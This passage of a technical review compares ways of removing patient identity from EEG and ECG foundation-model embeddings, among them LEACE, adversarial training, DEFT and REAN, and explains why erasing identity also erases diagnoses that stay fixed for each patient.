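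The 6 to 12 points therefore estimate the benefit for people recorded in both states. Fitting LEACE only on the people in the training set would show how much of that benefit carries over to other people. The same caveat applies to the comparison with simpler methods. Erasure raised LaBraM's accuracy to 87.5%, above the 84.7% of a classifier using standard spectral measurements, but those measurements had not been given the same correction.

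Lin and colleagues repeated the procedure on five more datasets that compare states within people. In the three with an established EEG marker, including one on imagined movement and one on responses to sounds, accuracy rose by 4 to 27 points with every model. In the two without a marker, accuracy fell in five of six combinations of dataset and model, by as much as 18 points. The paper reports *p* = 0.00024 for the gains, but this treats 12 such combinations as independent. Counting each of the four datasets with a marker once (these three and an earlier one) gives 1/16, or about 0.06. The pattern is plausible, but the losses show that erasing patient identity can reduce accuracy even when the label is a state.

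It also does not always remove identity. A nonlinear probe still identified the person in 56% of REVE's windows on the sleep data and 40% on the stress data, but never in more than 7% for LaBraM or CBraMod. REVE's 3% on the arithmetic data may understate how much identity remained, because that dataset has fewer than half as many windows for training the probe. Two people can have the same average embedding and still differ in how their recordings spread around it, and a clustering algorithm might also pick up those differences.

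### When the diagnosis is linked to what is erased

Researchers sometimes want to erase only one characteristic, such as sex or the recording device. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this creates a dilemma when the characteristic is associated with the diagnosis. Suppose that ill men and ill women have the same average embedding $m_1$, and healthy men and women have the same average $m_0$, so sex is no longer linearly readable among people with the same diagnosis. If a share $\pi_M$ of the men and $\pi_W$ of the women are ill, the averages of all men and all women still differ by

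$$(\pi_M-\pi_W)(m_1-m_0)$$

This is zero only if the disease is equally common in both sexes or the two diagnoses have the same average embedding. Ordinary LEACE forces it to be zero, so when the disease is more common in one sex, the method either leaves sex readable among people with the same diagnosis or removes the disease's linear signal.

He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where a visible chest tube often accompanies a collapsed lung. After LEACE, an attack on the embeddings detected the tubes less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE also reduced diagnostic accuracy. The team's own variant, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis, recovered most of that loss. Mussabayeva and colleagues seem to have met the same problem in ECGs when they removed CLEF-Small's device direction.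 Its diagnoses became less accurate, so they rejected the remedy.

### Adversarial training

All the methods so far leave the encoder as it is. Changing the positive pairs can reduce the reward for recognising the patient, whereas adversarial training adds a penalty for it. A second classifier tries to identify the patient from the embedding, and the encoder learns to make it fail while still predicting the label:

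$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\;\max_{\phi}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(\theta,\psi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{patient}}(\theta,\phi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the encoder, $\psi$ for the label classifier and $\phi$ for the patient classifier, and each *L* is a classification error. Training adjusts the patient classifier to reduce its errors and the encoder to increase them. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the encoder's training gives to increasing those errors compared with predicting the label.

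In 2015, Ganin and Lempitsky proposed a way to remove patient identity in one pass, by reversing the sign of the patient classifier's training signal when it reaches the encoder. Deng and colleagues cite EEG studies from 2020 and 2024 that used adversarial training to detect seizures in patients outside the training data.

Deng and colleagues also tested gradient reversal on current EEG foundation models. On an emotion dataset with nine classes, CBraMod's balanced accuracy in new people was 0.557 with gradient reversal and 0.539 with ordinary fine-tuning. Drawing the training samples more evenly from each person gave 0.544 by itself, so the penalty on identity added little. On imagined movements, gradient reversal scored lower than adding a few extra layers with no penalty on identity, at 0.475 versus 0.481 with CBraMod and 0.514 versus 0.548 with LaBraM.

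A more basic weakness is that the encoder is trained to make one particular patient classifier fail. A different classifier, or the same one retrained on the finished embeddings, may still identify the patient.

### Two branches

DEFT, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, tries to give identity somewhere else to go. It splits the output of a foundation model into a "content" branch, which predicts the label, and a "style" branch, which is meant to collect stable characteristics of the person. Four additional training terms shape the branches. One pulls together the style of recordings from the same person, much like training on patient pairs. Another requires that the two branches together can reconstruct the original embedding. The other two keep style steady during a recording and make content vary more than style:

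$$\max\bigl(0,\;m+\mathrm{Var}(\text{style})-\mathrm{Var}(\text{content})\bigr)$$

where *m* is the required margin. Training needs to know who each recording comes from, but using the finished model doesn't.

Deng and colleagues compared DEFT with ordinary fine-tuning for four foundation models on six datasets, always testing on new people. DEFT raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.046 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.075), and the average gain per model ranged from 0.021 for LaBraM to 0.063 for CBraMod. One of the largest gains, for CSBrain on the emotion data, is doubtful. The scores from ordinary fine-tuning varied so widely between runs that at least one run must have nearly failed, and in the run for which the paper gives full results, DEFT gained less than 0.01. The average gain over the other 23 combinations of model and dataset is roughly 0.04.

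Another exception came in one complete set of single runs, where DEFT slightly lowered CSBrain's accuracy at recognising depression. The test sets were also small, with five people for mental arithmetic and ten for depression, so a few unusual individuals could change the results considerably.

DEFT's gains can't come mainly from removing identity, because the content branch keeps most of it.

| Model and task | Person identified from content | Person identified from style |
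|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, emotion | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| CodeBrain, emotion | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| CBraMod, imagined movement | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| CBraMod, imagined speech | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| CBraMod, mental arithmetic | 17.3% | 17.7% |
| CBraMod, depression | 6.3% | 20.0% |

The style branch identifies people much better than the content branch only for depression. This isn't surprising, because DEFT rewards identity information in the style branch but never penalises it in the content branch. These probes averaged over the electrodes, but the classifier also receives the differences between electrodes, which DEFT copies unchanged into both branches.

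DEFT does seem to improve the separation of states within a person. Deng and colleagues subtracted each person's average and found that, on five of the six datasets, classes were further apart relative to their spread in the content branch than in the original embeddings. The exception was imagined speech, though accuracy rose there too.

The assumption behind the split is also a problem for chronic disease. Depression, like head shape, is stable during a recording, so a rule that assigns stable features to style could remove the diagnosis from the content branch. Deng and colleagues recommend using validation data to choose the strength of that rule when the label is a trait. With CBraMod, accuracy for depression rose from 0.853 to 0.947 on one dataset, but only from 0.497 to 0.544 in a check on another, which is barely better than guessing.

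### Altering the ECG itself

To protect privacy, *REAN* (Ki, Park and colleagues, 2026) alters the ECG before any embedding is computed. A network adds a small correction to each eight-second, single-lead recording, at most 8% of the recording's voltage range at any point. The network is trained to make three fixed classifiers fail at recognising the person, sex and age, while keeping the arrhythmia recognisable to a fourth.

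The argument for this method is that if the directions that most affect diagnosis and identity are at right angles, a small step that hides the person should leave the diagnosis unchanged. For each recording, Ki and colleagues calculated which small change would most affect the diagnosis and which would most affect the recognition of personal characteristics. The angle between the two averaged 89.8°. They obtained a similar angle, 93.8°, when they compared changes to the network's parameters instead of the signal.

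But Ki and colleagues acknowledge that random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions would also be roughly at right angles. The angle between such directions is almost always within a few degrees of 90°. The measured angles varied more than that, with 1.5% outside the range from 80° to 100°, and 8 to 17% outside it with other types of classifier. For some recordings, the changes that hid the person and those that altered the diagnosis therefore overlapped more than chance would predict.

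As further evidence, the team point out that random noise ruined the diagnosis while REAN's corrections did not. But the noise distorted the signal by 24%, compared with 5.6% for REAN, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

REAN reduced identification accuracy among 186 people from 96.4% to zero, while the AUC for arrhythmias stayed at 0.999. But a new classifier that the attacker trained on altered ECGs identified 88.6% of recordings. REAN mostly makes existing classifiers fail instead of removing the information they use. An encoder trained on the altered ECGs could learn to recognise patients again, and a change of 5.6% would probably have little effect on the distances between raw waveforms.

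Ki and colleagues divided each person's recording by time, so every patient appears in the training, validation and test data. Their diagnostic result may therefore depend on the arrhythmia classifier having been trained on the same patients it was tested on. They leave tests on new patients to future work.

### Why a trait diagnosis disappears with identity

All these methods have the same limit when each person has a fixed diagnosis. The average embedding of the ill group is a weighted average of its patients' averages, and the same is true of the healthy group. If a method gives every patient the same average, both groups also have that average, and no linear classifier can separate them. Lin and colleagues therefore do not report how erasure affects diagnosis for Alzheimer's disease or stress.

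More thorough methods can't escape this. Let *z* be the embedding, *p* the patient and *y* the diagnosis. Because the patient determines the diagnosis, the mutual information satisfies

$$I(z;y)\le I(z;p)$$

If a diagnosis is the same across all of a patient's recordings, removing all information about patient identity from an embedding also removes all information about the diagnosis. An adversarial method that fully succeeded against the patient classifier would therefore leave the diagnosis classifier no better than chance.

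The limit applies to removing all identity information, and in principle one could remove only part of it. Identifying one of the 65 people in the Alzheimer's dataset takes about six bits, while the diagnosis takes one. But it is hard to know which bit to keep. Any other division of those people into groups of 36 and 29 would also fit in one bit, and without the diagnoses, nothing in the embeddings shows which division is medically relevant.

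Researchers who have the diagnoses could remove the differences between patients within each diagnosis, using an approach similar to He and colleagues' method. This would keep the average difference between ill and healthy people, but it would preserve a difference between randomly assigned groups equally well, so they would have to test the result on patients left out of the fitting. The approach would also be useless for finding subtypes, because every patient with the disease would have the same average embedding.

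### Collecting different data

The most direct solution is to record the same people with and without the condition. Patients with intermittent atrial fibrillation can provide such recordings, as can patients recorded before and after treatment. For dementia, studies that follow healthy older people for years could supply recordings from before and after onset. Lin and colleagues regard this as impossible because each person's diagnosis is fixed, but that is true only of a dataset collected at one time.

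Hospital archives already contain ECGs of the same people before and after a heart attack. The patients' age, the electrodes and the machines will also have changed between recordings, so researchers would need to compare these patients with people who stayed healthy over a similar period.

Including more people also helps, because chance differences between ill and healthy groups shrink as the groups grow. More recordings of the same people do not have this effect. The groups still have to be matched, because systematic differences remain, such as the ten-year age gap in the separate Alzheimer's dataset that Brookshire and colleagues used.

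When neither is possible, researchers can check whether a classifier depends on a known effect of the disease. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kopčanová and colleagues, who found that Alzheimer's disease changes the rhythms of the EEG but not its 1/f background. A classifier that detects the disease through this effect should do worse without those rhythms. When Lin and colleagues removed the rhythmic peaks, accuracy for Alzheimer's disease changed by at most half a percentage point in each of the three models.

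This is a reason to doubt that the good scores for Alzheimer's disease reflect the established marker, but it isn't conclusive. The fitting may have left some of the rhythms in the signal. The team also trained a new classifier on the altered recordings, and that classifier could have learned to use other signs of the disease. Applying the original classifier to the altered recordings would be a more direct test of what it had used.

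The table compares the methods by what they need, which labels they suit and how they are most likely to fail.

| Method | Data needed | Suitable labels | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each patient's average | several recordings per patient, including new ones | states, in similar proportions | misplaces disease when proportions differ |
| Aligning EEG covariance | several segments per person | states, in similar proportions | same, and leaves the slope of the 1/f background |
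| Clustering within each person | many recordings per person | states | no reliable way to match clusters between people |
| LEACE | patient identities, and fewer patients than dimensions | states | nonlinear traces of identity; no guarantee for new patients |
| Erasure within each diagnosis | diagnoses and the characteristic to erase | states or traits, if the characteristic occurs with every diagnosis | erases subtypes if the characteristic is patient identity |
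| Adversarial training | patient identities and labels | states | a newly trained classifier may still find the patient |
| DEFT | patient identities and labels | mainly states | identity stays in the content branch |
| REAN | identities, sex, age and arrhythmia labels | states (tested only on arrhythmias) | retrained classifiers recover identity |
| Recording both states | repeated recordings over time | states, and traits with an onset | slow; age and equipment also change |
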